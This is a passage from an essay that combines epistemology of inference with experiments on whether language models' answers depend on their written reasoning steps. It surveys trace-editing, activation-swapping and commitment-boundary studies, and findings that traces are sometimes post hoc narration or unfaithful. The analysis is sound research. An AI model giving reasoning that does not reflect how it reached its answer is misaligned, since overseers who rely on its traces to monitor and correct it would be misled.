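where ε is small. Højer, who doubts that language models reason, says that a good score would show only that the model's outputs are stable. He is right, since a model that ignored its trace completely would score perfectly. The experimenter also has to make changes that should alter the answer. It would be better to compare final answers than next tokens, because a rewording can reasonably affect the wording that follows.

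For the trace "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68.", the possible explanations predict different results:

| Change to the trace | If the model uses the meaning | If only the extra passes help | If the wording jogs retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "twenty seventeens make three hundred and forty" | 408 | 408 | 408 less often, especially with rarer wordings |
| Write "17 × 20 = 350" | 418 | 408 | No special reason for 418 |
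| Put in the same number of dots | 408 less often | 408 | 408 less often |

The experiment needs harder problems than this one, whose answer a model may have memorized. The rewordings also need to be natural, since odd phrasing can cause mistakes even when a person understands it.

An answer of 418 would show that the altered number mattered, but it wouldn't refute every version of Kambhampati's hypothesis. The model might retrieve 418 because it has often seen 350 and 68 added together. What it retrieves would still depend on which numbers it has written, though, and on Broome's account recall can still be rule-following. Retrieval at each step is therefore compatible with the steps affecting the answer through their meaning, whereas Kambhampati's stronger claim, that it barely matters what the words are, rules this out.

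## Whether "therefore" expresses taking premises to support a conclusion

Suppose a model answers 418 when an experimenter changes the 340 it wrote to 350. The written number then affects the answer, but Boghossian's taking condition also requires the model to take its premises to support its conclusion. The "Therefore" before 408 in the specimen trace may seem to show that the model does this, because people write "therefore" when they think one thing follows from another.

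### The two parts of the condition

Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers must be "taking his premises to support his conclusion" and "drawing his conclusion because of that fact". A person can meet the first condition without meeting the second. The teacher who remembers that 17 × 24 is 408 can see that 340 and 68 support this answer, but if she gives it from memory, she doesn't give it because of that support.

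McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reject Boghossian's condition and distinguish it from some weaker claims. One, which they call the Consequence Condition, is that a person who infers q from p takes p to support q. This condition leaves open what led her to the conclusion. She might even count as taking p to support q simply because she has reasoned from one to the other. A still weaker claim is that inferring q from p commits her to p's supporting q. People are committed to many consequences of their beliefs that they have never thought about, so she could be committed to p's supporting q without taking p to support q.

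McHugh and Way also distinguish taking p to support q from treating p as support for q. Someone who steps onto a frozen pond without thinking treats the ice as strong enough, since her action makes sense only if it is, but she need not have represented it as strong. A model that writes 408 on the basis of 340 and 68 treats them as support for 408 in the same sense, but the taking condition requires the thinker to represent the support.

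Boghossian thinks we need the condition to explain how inferring can be something a person does in order to work out what her beliefs support. He also uses it to explain a difference between mathematicians and scientists. If you point out that a step is not deductively valid, a mathematician should be disturbed, whereas a scientist may have meant only that the evidence makes the conclusion likely. They seem to differ in how they take the premises to bear on the conclusion. McHugh and Way accept this about people who have a view on whether the premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely, but point out that one can reason without any such view.

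### Why the taking can't be one more premise

Taking premises to support a conclusion can't just be a matter of believing that they do and reasoning from that belief together with the premises. Lewis Carroll showed why in 1895. In his story, a tortoise accepts p and "if p then q" but asks Achilles why he should accept q. Achilles offers a further premise, that if p and "if p then q" are both true, then q is true. The tortoise accepts it and asks the same question again. Adding premises doesn't help, because he still has to infer q from whatever premises he has accepted.

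The same holds for a trace. Before answering, a model could write "340 and 68 add up to the product". That would add one more line to the input to later forward passes, but something would still have to get the model from those lines to 408. So a model could not meet the taking condition just by writing more. If it meets the condition at all, it does so partly in its forward passes.

Another difficulty is that the model writes "therefore" before "408", but the attitude that 340 and 68 support 408 has 408 as part of its content. If the layers had already worked out the answer, the word could express that attitude. If they hadn't, the word signalled that some conclusion followed before the model had reached a particular one. People do this too, when they say "so..." and pause to do the sum. Their "so" can't express a completed taking, whatever happens after the pause.

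### Arguments for dropping the condition

Boghossian finds no satisfactory account of what the taking is. If it is a background belief, for example, we need to know how it differs from a premise. The difference seems to be that the thinker bases her conclusion on the premise and not on the background belief, but the account was meant to explain basing. Boghossian still keeps the condition, though Wright (2012) thinks we should drop it.

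Besides the regress, another objection concerns how taking premises to support a conclusion could be rational. If a detective infers from the fingerprints on a weapon that the butler used it, she presumably has to be rational in believing that the fingerprints support this. McHugh and Way ask how she could be. She can't see a relation of support as she sees the fingerprints, and if she inferred it from a general principle about fingerprints, she would also have to be rational in taking that principle to support it.

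Smithies adds, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, that the taking condition excludes too many thinkers. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to know who is there, and it is hard to see how except by inference, yet she has no concept of support. She can also choose chocolate ice cream for the reason that she likes it, without representing her liking as a reason. Smithies asks why believing for a reason should require more than acting for a reason does.

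In *Reasoning and Reflection*, Boghossian (2016) replies that taking can be tacit. Someone who learns explicit rules for operating a lift soon presses the buttons while thinking about other things, but the rules still guide her, and she tries to recall them if something goes wrong. He thinks some rules, such as those of our language, may have guided us tacitly from the start. He admits he can't say much about how tacit guidance works, which makes the reply hard to assess.

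The toddler case has little bearing on language models, which can write at length about whether evidence supports a claim. Smithies's other main argument is more relevant, because it concerns the condition's original purpose, which was to distinguish inferring from one thought merely causing another. He returns to Boghossian's depressive and supposes that the man does take his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering. If these attitudes then cause him, by mere association, to believe that he is the King of Spain, he has obviously not inferred it. But the same attitudes could cause him, by the same kind of association, to believe that the world is full of suffering. He would then believe this partly because he took a premise to support it, but he still would not have inferred it. Boghossian concedes that the taking must cause the conclusion in the right way, but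 doesn't say what that way is.

Finding a state inside a model that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion wouldn't be enough to show that the model infers. If Smithies and McHugh and Way are right, failing to find such a state wouldn't show that the model doesn't infer.

### The oddity of denying the support

In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil thinks that the taking condition is made plausible by remarks like "It rained last night; therefore the streets are wet. But the rain is no reason to think that they're wet." When we try to imagine someone who infers without taking her premises to support her conclusion, we imagine someone who could sensibly say such a thing, and nobody could.

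Hlobil thinks that an account of inference has to explain this oddity, and that an account of taking is useful only if it helps to do so. Two judgments can contradict each other because both have contents, but drawing a conclusion seems to be an act without a content of its own, so it is puzzling how it can conflict with the judgment that the premises don't support the conclusion.

Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, extends the point to people who suspend judgment. It is also irrational to draw a conclusion while thinking that, for all you know, the inference is bad. He uses this to argue against the idea that taking is an intuition, or a way things seem. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer, but you can rationally believe that they are equal. If taking were an intuition, you could likewise rationally reject it while still drawing the conclusion.

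Hlobil also denies that taking is a belief, because you can get a belief from someone else's word. Suppose a reliable mathematician tells you that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic. You may then believe the theorem on her word, but you can't yet infer it from the axioms yourself. Hlobil proposes that inferring resembles judging. Judging attaches a force to a proposition, and inferring attaches a different force to a structured collection of propositions. In Broome's terms, the whole step would have a mark of its own in addition to the marks on its parts.

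McHugh and Way explain the oddity without assuming that inferring involves taking the premises to support the conclusion. Someone who infers q from p while denying that p supports q is making a mistake by her own standards, and they think this is irrational enough to explain how strange she sounds. They compare her with someone who says, "It's raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is." This sounds just as strange, but believing something can't always involve a further belief that you have a reason to believe it, or having one belief would require having infinitely many.

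The comparison shows that the oddity doesn't prove that people represent premises as supporting a conclusion whenever they infer. McHugh and Way accept, however, that inferring commits a person to that support in a weak sense, since her inference is defensible only if the premises do support the conclusion. It is easier to look for this commitment in a trace than to look for a hidden representation, because the commitment affects what someone can go on to say.

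### Rules built into the thinker

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum start with the transition between thoughts and bring in endorsement later. They suggest that some minds are built so that a thought with one structure leads to a thought with another, which they call a bare inferential transition. For example, the thought that Bertha is a brown cow leads to the thought that Bertha is a cow, and the same would happen with any adjective and noun of the same kind. Tiredness or brain damage can interrupt such a transition, but a contrary belief can't. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress doesn't start.

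They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds and then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. A mere association between p and q should work in both directions.

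Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then imagine a logician who holds that modus ponens is invalid. Her mind still moves from "apples are red" and "if something is red, it is coloured" to "apples are coloured", though she rejects the step. Other people make the same transition and are also disposed to think "apples are red, therefore they are coloured". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call this disposition to endorse the step "explicit taking".

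A reasoning model is disposed to write sentences with "therefore" in them, so it comes close to meeting this description, provided that the word expresses the concept. However, the logician reaches the same conclusion as everyone else without endorsing the step, so endorsement can't be what produces the conclusion. Explicit taking in this sense is the attitude Boghossian wants, but it doesn't meet his requirement that the thinker draw the conclusion because of that attitude. The built-in rule produces the conclusion, and would do so whether or not anyone wrote "therefore".

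Their account suggests testing a model with nonsense. Given "If the glorp is frim, it has no tasp" and "The glorp is frim", a model with the rule should conclude that the glorp has no tasp. Given the same conditional and "The glorp has no tasp", it should not conclude that the glorp is frim. The account also predicts that inferential and associative links break differently. If you learn that bananas are really red, you stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. An association between bananas and yellow would weaken only as you encountered one without the other. A model that stopped going from "banana" to "yellow" after a single sentence saying that bananas are red would be behaving like someone who infers.

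### What the word itself does

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the example "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." A speaker who says this asserts that the man is English and that he is brave. By using "therefore," she also commits herself to the claim that his bravery follows from his being English, but Grice did not count this as part of what she strictly says. If the man is both English and brave, she has said nothing false, even though being English doesn't make people brave. "Therefore" signals support without asserting it, which is one reason not to treat it as an extra premise.

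Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes assertion as undertaking a commitment. Others may rely on what a speaker asserts, and they may challenge it, in which case she has to defend or withdraw it. Applied to "therefore", this means the speaker offers her earlier claims as what entitles her to the later one, and anyone can object that they don't. Brandom's account concerns what she is answerable for and doesn't require that any particular state caused her conclusion.

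McHugh and Way suggest that "so" may simply mark that the speaker is making an inference. People also infer without using the word. In *The Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, Nes (2015) describes seeing his partner's car in the drive and concluding that she is home. He doubts that he needs to say "so" to himself, even when the inference is conscious.

So someone can use "therefore" correctly without the word expressing a state that explains her conclusion. A court interpreter translating a lawyer's argument has to know where "therefore" belongs, and would notice if the lawyer misplaced it. She signals the support that Grice describes, but the conclusion is the lawyer's. A language model has learned where people put the word from a vast number of sentences, so we would expect it to use "therefore" correctly whether or not it infers.

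### Tests on a trace

Deleting "therefore" is the easiest test and probably the least informative. If a model still answers 408 without the word, it may be like Nes, who doesn't need it. If the model does worse, the word may have helped only by indicating that an answer was due. An experimenter could check this by replacing "therefore" with "Answer:".

Replacing the word is a better test of whether the model understands it. After "Her car is in the drive. Therefore she is", the natural continuation is "at home", and after "Nevertheless she is" it is something like "out". Reversing the relation is a harder test. "The streets are wet, so it rained" sensibly offers the wet streets as evidence of rain. "It rained because the streets are wet" joins the same two sentences but reverses cause and effect. A model that had learned only that rain and wet streets go together would accept both. But the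 court interpreter would pass all these tests, so they establish only competence with the word.

Hlobil's oddity allows a more precise measurement. Let d be the sentence "But p does not support q", and compare how probable the model makes it after an inference and after a mere list:

O = log P(d | "p, so q") − log P(d | "p. Also, q")

If "so" commits the writer to the premise supporting the conclusion, O should be negative when the same writer continues, but it need not be when somebody else speaks next. In one of Nes's dialogues, A says that Clinton is visiting Iowa, so she'll run, and B replies that visiting Iowa doesn't mean that she'll run, which is an ordinary objection. The dialogue becomes absurd only if A agrees with B and then again concludes from the visit that she'll run. A model that tracks commitments should treat the same sentence differently depending on who says it. It could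 have learned this from how people argue, so a good score would be better evidence for Brandom's kind of commitment than for Boghossian's kind of state.

An experimenter can also deny that the premises support the conclusion and see how the model responds. If she writes that 340 and 68 don't give the product, a model that takes them to do so should defend the step. It should also give up a bad step when she objects to it. She needs to test both, because a model that gives in to every objection would also give up the bad step. She could also adapt Boghossian's mathematician case by remarking "that's only likely," which should lead a model to withdraw a step in a proof but not one in a diagnosis.

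Boghossian explains why asking for the ground can't settle the matter, though it seems more direct. A person's saying that p was her reason may be very good evidence that it was, but doesn't make p her reason, because a reason has to have helped bring about the conclusion. The evidence is weaker for a written trace, because a model asked why it answered 408 can find 340 and 68 in its own trace and cite them, even if neither affected the answer.

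An experimenter can test whether the model distinguishes support from truth by adding a non sequitur, such as "17 is odd, therefore 17 × 24 is even." The premise and the conclusion are both true, but the product is even because 24 is. A model that checked only whether each statement was true would accept the line. A model that objected to the "therefore" would be assessing whether the premise supports the conclusion, at least in a line it did not write.

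None of these tests isolates the "because" in Boghossian's condition. A test that did would have to change the support while keeping the premise the same. Suppose Nes learns that his partner's car broke down last week and hasn't moved since. The car is still in the drive, but he no longer has much reason to think that she is home. If a model told this drops the conclusion, it depends on more than the sentence about the car. But Smithies could say that the model has adjusted to a change in the support without representing it.

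To answer him, researchers would have to find a state in the network that represents the car as a sign that she is home, and alter it directly, much as Brauer and her colleagues copied cached vectors from one question into another. If the model still accepted that the car was there but no longer concluded that she was home, the state would play the role Boghossian requires of a taking. The King of Spain case would still be a problem, because a state can have this effect without having it in the right way.

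## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

If a model draws its conclusion because of the steps it has written, those steps must at least help produce the answer. Researchers can test this by changing a step and letting the model continue.

### Two paths to an answer

A question can lead to an answer in two ways:

> question → trace → answer
>
> question → answer

On the first path, the model writes steps in response to the question and gets the answer from them. On the second, it gets the answer directly from the question, and the steps don't affect the answer. Both paths are available while the model writes, because the question remains in its input. The causal diagram in *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows the first path and includes the model's internal knowledge as another influence. That knowledge can make the second path possible, since a model that has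 memorized the answer to 17 × 24 doesn't need to work it out.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small networks on sums in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a network should write 18 − 19 and then 96. It could compute 96 from 18 − 19, which they call stepwise reasoning, or from 2 × 9 − 19, which they call skip-step reasoning. The text is the same either way, so they replaced the first number in the middle step to tell which kind a network used. If that step becomes 20 − 19, a stepwise network answers 1, while a skip-step network still answers 96. Networks trained on correct examples were stepwise, probably because one operation is simpler to learn than two. When enough middle steps in the training data were wrong, the networks learned skip-step reasoning instead.

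This kind of test gives a definition of dependence. Let s be a step that the model wrote and s′ a version that an experimenter puts in its place. The answer depends on the step if, for some s′,

P(answer | question, earlier steps, do(s′)) ≠ P(answer | question, earlier steps, do(s))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the step, regardless of what the model would have written. The question stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from the change to the trace.

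### Changing 340 to 350

If an experimenter changes the written 340 in the example to 350, a model that uses that line should answer 418. If it still answers 408 without mentioning the change, it did not use the line.

A model that bypasses its written steps may still have calculated the answer in steps, rather than having it from the start. For example, it might have worked out 17 × 20 again in its forward passes and added 68 to that result, without using the written number.

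The model could also write "Wait, 17 × 20 is 340" and go on to answer 408. Its answer would not have changed, but it would clearly have responded to the line. Or it might answer 428, which differs from its original answer but does not follow from 350. Studies differ in how they count these two outcomes, and this affects their results.

### Early tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several of these methods in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave eight multiple-choice tests to a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Its reasoning traces averaged four sentences.

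They first cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

In another experiment, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the trace, and the original model continued from there. One problem said that 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and that 24% of those owners have at least four. When the trace said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated that 6% of the people own at least four, instead of 7.2%. The options didn't include 6%, so it chose 4.67%. Inserting mistakes changed the most answers on nearly the same tests as cutting the trace short did.

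Rewording the traces, by contrast, had little effect on accuracy in almost every test. So on AQuA, the model's answers seemed to depend on what the steps meant rather than how they were phrased, as expected if the model uses their meaning.

Written steps can affect answers without improving them much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing out steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the steps more than they did in any other test except AQuA.

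Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies less on its steps when it can answer without them. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing out its steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, as did models of any given size on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled, but point out that such reasoning can still be faithful, as when a teacher accurately records how they did an earlier sum.

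### Edits on easier and harder questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of difficulty in more detail, mainly on Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's 9-billion-parameter model. They used math word problems from GSM8K, exam questions in many subjects from MMLU, and difficult puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. They took traces that had led to a right answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They did this 21,238 times, and later repeated the experiment on two other models.

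The table gives the share of edits that led to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma's GSM8K result in the first row is hard to compare with its results on the other two tests, because Jia and Mu altered numbers and operations on GSM8K but used other kinds of edits on the others, such as asserting a wrong answer or denying a fact. When they tried those other kinds on GSM8K, only 6.5% led to wrong answers. When they altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% did. So the low figure on GSM8K isn't due to the kind of edit. The kind of edit can still matter, since other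 edits to the BIG-Bench Hard arithmetic problems led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time.

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from within MMLU, where the format and the edits were the same across subjects. Edits led to wrong answers in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, one of Gemma's best subjects, and in 53.7% of cases on questions about global facts.

The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people checked a sample of the results and found that the scoring had counted some right answers as wrong. In the randomly drawn part of the sample, they put the rate for BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the benchmarks stayed in the same order but the differences between them shrank.

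Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answers come to depend on its written steps as it nears the limit of its ability. Llama fits this, since it was less accurate than Gemma and made more errors after an edit. The DeepSeek model doesn't fit, because it was the least accurate of the three on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard but rarely went wrong because of an edit. Unlike the other two, it had learned from a reasoning model to write long traces, and Jia and Mu think this made it more likely to check its steps. How many of its right answers came from corrections depends heavily on the definition of a correction.

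### Swapping activations

A drawback of editing the text is that the trace no longer agrees with the question, and the model may react to the conflict. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, left the text alone and changed the network's activations, the vectors it computes at each position.

Their prompts listed facts of the form "The r of X is Y" about invented names. The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write the name it reached at each step. They then changed one fact so that one step would reach a different name, and recorded the activations where the model wrote that name. Finally, they reran the original prompt and replaced one layer's activations at that step with the recorded ones. In the specimen, this would be like leaving "340" on the page while giving the network the activations for "350".

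They counted the final answer as depending on a step only if swapping the step's activations changed the answer to the one that the other name led to. In Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, swapping them in layer 8 of 36 did this in 76.9% of cases. Putting the same activations at a random position changed the answer this way in about 11% of cases. Swapping the activations of the original fact in the prompt did so in 83%, roughly the highest rate the method could be expected to find. By layer 20, swapping a step's activations had no effect, presumably because the relevant information had already passed to later positions.

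When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the written names instead, 88.2% of answers changed as predicted. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps, most of all on short chains, where the difference was 20 percentage points.

Another explanation is that a swap in layer 8 leaves the original name's keys and values in the layers below, where later passes can still read them, whereas editing the text replaces the name in every layer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also suggest that a model may change its answer after an edit because it rereads its transcript. But a model that rereads a written step and uses it does depend on that step, so text editing is the more direct test of whether the writing matters. The swap also shows that the activations at the step carry its content into the answer.

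### A weaker model can depend on its steps more or less

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, swapping activations changed the answer as predicted in only 54.8% of cases. The figure fell from 68% on chains of two steps to 30% on chains of six, while in Qwen3-4B it stayed between 75% and 79%. Here the weaker model depends less on its steps, especially in longer chains. Jia and Mu found that models depended on their steps most when the tasks were hardest, and that Llama depended on them more than the stronger Gemma did.

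Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Jia and Mu in effect count any wrong answer after an edit, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the predicted wrong answer.

| Answer after 340 becomes 350 | If any wrong answer counts | If only the predicted answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| 418 | Dependence | Dependence |
| 428 | Dependence | No dependence |
| 408 | No dependence | No dependence |

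A weak model makes more slips, so it will often give an answer like 428, which raises its score on the looser standard and lowers it on the stricter one. Slips also add up over a long chain. If the experimenter alters the second of six steps, the model must get four more lookups right to reach the predicted answer. If it gets each one right 80% of the time, it will reach that answer only 41% of the time, even if it uses every step. In keeping with this, Qwen3-1.7B's score on the edited text, measured by the same strict standard, also fell as the chains grew longer.

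Slips can't be the whole explanation, because fewer than one in five swaps led to a wrong answer other than the predicted one, and often the answer didn't change. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take the unchanged answers to mean that the small model's steps are partly narration. But to answer correctly without using them, the model would have to follow as many as six facts without writing anything down, and it failed more than half of the problems even with written steps. It may instead have used more information from the layers that the swap didn't reach.

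The tasks also make different demands. On BIG-Bench Hard, a weak model often can't find the answer without its steps, so an error in one is likely to mislead it. In the lookup task, a weak model needs the skill to continue correctly from an altered step. A model may therefore need its steps but use them badly.

### The point of commitment

Even if a model uses its early steps, it may settle on an answer long before it stops writing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for that point in three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The numbers in their names give their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. After each sentence of a trace, they cut it off, added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded how confident the model was in its most likely answer. If pᵢ is that confidence after sentence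 i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

i\* = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is greatest

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the model mostly settled on its answer in a single sentence. That sentence came between 43% and 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the test. Gemma settled much earlier, between 13% and 23% of the way through. Before settling, gpt-oss-20b often favoured one answer with some confidence and then switched to another. Afterwards, many sentences began with hedging or rechecking, but the answer stayed the same.

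Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for a set of competition problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and cut the trace off there, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary and left the rest of the trace intact, it kept its answer in 95%. The comparison is uneven because the model still had all the correct earlier steps in the second case. When they changed half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs. The later steps can therefore affect the answer, even though the model would usually have given the same answer without them.

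Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effect on the answer, but warn against concluding that the steps are useless. Forcing an answer shows only what the model would say if it had to stop there, so it can't distinguish an empty recheck from a real one that found nothing wrong. In Broome's example, a person adds up a column twice and gets the same total. The second addition is still a real check, because she would have changed her answer if the totals had differed. A better test would be to put an error before the boundary and see whether the model catches it in the later steps.

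If the model settles on 408 as soon as it has written "17 × 4 = 68", both products could still have been its premises. But no written step could have been a premise for an answer that the model settled on before writing any steps. Scalena and colleagues left out the traces in which the model was already right without any steps, so their results don't show how often this happens. Lanham and colleagues' results on science questions suggest that it is common on easy ones.

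### Larger models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 larger models, including commercial ones, by deleting one sentence at a time. On GSM8K, this changed the answer in 9% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but in 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 91% for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes individual steps matter.

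Both the low and the high figures are hard to interpret. A model may fill in a missing sentence from the others, just as anyone could restore "17 × 20 = 340" to the specimen. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, solved 2% of the GSM8K problems without steps and 96% with them, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1% of the time. It clearly needed the steps as a whole, even if it could do without any one of them.

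Basu and Chakraborty consider this objection, but their argument against it doesn't work. They argue that if a model had k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step would change the answer in at most 1/k of cases. Deletions changed GPT-5.4's answer in 0.1% of cases on a test that asks whether a review is positive or negative, so they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But 1/k is only an upper limit. With just two routes, each enough on its own, deleting a step from one of them would never change the answer.

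The same test casts doubt on the high figures. When o4-mini had only one sentence of its trace, it gave its original answer in 1.6% of cases. The question has two possible answers, so guessing should have matched the original about half the time. Perhaps the shortened traces often kept the model from giving a usable answer. In commercial models that hide the raw trace, outsiders can delete sentences only from the text that the company returns.

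The more controlled experiments used models much smaller than the largest commercial ones. Jia and Mu's had 7 to 9 billion parameters, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's had at most 4 billion, and Scalena and colleagues' largest had 26 billion. Their percentages can't be carried over to the largest commercial models, and neither can the position of the commitment boundary, which varied widely even among three open models. If dependence on the written steps increases with difficulty, a stronger model should be able to solve many problems without them that a 9-billion-parameter model can solve only with them. But Jia and Mu tested no larger models, and their results for the DeepSeek model suggest that training can weaken the pattern.

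### Reasons that make no difference

Researchers who measure dependence are looking for something close to what philosophers call basing, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. But a person can hold a belief for a reason without the belief depending on that reason. Suppose two colleagues separately tell you that a meeting is cancelled, and you believe it on the word of both. You would still believe it if only one of them had told you. Philosophers call such a belief overdetermined. Someone who tested your reasons by removing one at a time would wrongly conclude that you didn't believe it on the word of either colleague.

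A model could retrieve 408 from memory and also get it by adding 340 and 68. If an experimenter replaced the written 340 with 350, the model would still answer 408, even though the addition was one of the ways it got the answer.

The experimenter could block the other route before changing the step, for instance by preventing later passes from drawing on the question. If the model then answered 418, that would show it can get the answer from its steps. But it might have started using them only because of the block. Similarly, if you ignored your second colleague's message until the first turned out to be unreliable, the second message wasn't your reason before that.

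Measuring probabilities as well as answers would help. If writing 350 makes 418 more likely while 408 remains the most likely answer, the written number has some influence even when nothing else is blocked. Wang and colleagues measured how far the probabilities moved and how often the most likely answer stayed the same. The philosopher McCain (2012) similarly uses an interventionist account of causation to analyse basing. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he holds that this avoids the problem of overdetermination.

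The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a harder case in 1971. Tarot cards convince a lawyer that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then examines the evidence and works out a complicated argument that proves it. The crime is so horrible that, without the cards, he could not bring himself to accept the argument. Lehrer thought the argument gives the lawyer knowledge, even though the cards make him believe. Others reply that the lawyer has a good argument but doesn't base his belief on it.

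The lawyer resembles a model that retrieves 408 from memory and then writes a sound derivation. Even if Lehrer is right about knowledge, that doesn't show that the model inferred 408. The lawyer drew his conclusion from the cards, and finding a good argument afterwards doesn't change how he reached it.

### Influences that are not reasons

An answer can also depend on the written steps without being based on them. If an experimenter changes the specimen's last line to "Therefore 418" and the model then answers 418, the model may have just copied the number.

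Some of the dependence that Jia and Mu found may come from the model accepting an answer because the written steps state it. That can be sensible, but it is different from working the answer out from a premise. On MMLU, edits that asserted a wrong answer misled Gemma in 31% of cases, while edits that contradicted a factual premise misled it in 8.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 44% and 32%.

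Something can cause a belief without being the reason for it, as with Boghossian's depressive. Causal theories of basing therefore require a reason to cause the belief "in an appropriate way", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, though that way is hard to specify. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Jessie, whose brain lesion gives her groundless beliefs. The lesion explains why she has them, but it isn't her reason for them. A strange edit could likewise change a model's answer without giving the model any reason for the new one.

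To rule out copying and confusion, the experimenter should check that the answer changes in the right way for many different edits. If she replaces 340 with x and 68 with y, a model that adds the two numbers should answer x + y. It can't copy that answer from the trace, because the trace doesn't contain it. The answer should also stay the same when she rewords a step or changes a number in an irrelevant remark. A model could pass all these checks even if its trace omits another influence on its answer, such as a hint in the question.

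The program that lists the Catalan numbers would pass too, since each term it prints depends in the right way on the earlier ones, but it isn't disposed to reconsider any of them. According to one account in Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017), you base a belief on a reason if you are disposed to revise or give up the belief when you lose the reason. If a user shows the model that 17 × 20 is not 350, it should withdraw its answer of 418. The program would keep calculating from a wrong term even if a user pointed out the error.

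## Problems that a single pass cannot solve

Experiments that edit a trace are hard to interpret when the model could have reached the answer without it. But some problems take more sequential operations than the network can carry out in one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results before it can reach the answer.

### Why layers limit a single pass

Each layer takes input only from the one below, so information in a network with 40 layers can move up at most 40 times before the program draws a token. A longer question adds positions where the network can compute, but no layers. Once the model has written a token, the next pass can build on it with all 40 layers.

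A layer does more than one operation, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count them. Their measure is the longest chain of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the chain has at most

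4370 + 8 log₂ T

operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only eight operations to the chain, whereas writing one more token adds a whole pass. The limit for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11,662. That sounds like a lot, but the network uses up many operations on routine work. Adding up a thousand numbers two at a time, for example, takes ten rounds.

### Five cups

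Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and someone gives a model a list of swaps. The model can write down the arrangement after each swap.

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Places 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| Places 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| Places 1 and 2 | E C D A B |

The model needs only the previous line and the next swap to write each line of the trace. A list of 1,000 swaps makes the trace longer but doesn't make any single line harder to write. Without a trace, the model has to work out the final arrangement from the whole list in one pass.

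The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, while making the same swaps in the opposite order turns it into C A B.

### What the theorems establish

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines what a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, can compute as it writes more steps. The paper assumes that the network stores each number in about log n bits, where n is the length of the input, which is just enough to record a position in the text.

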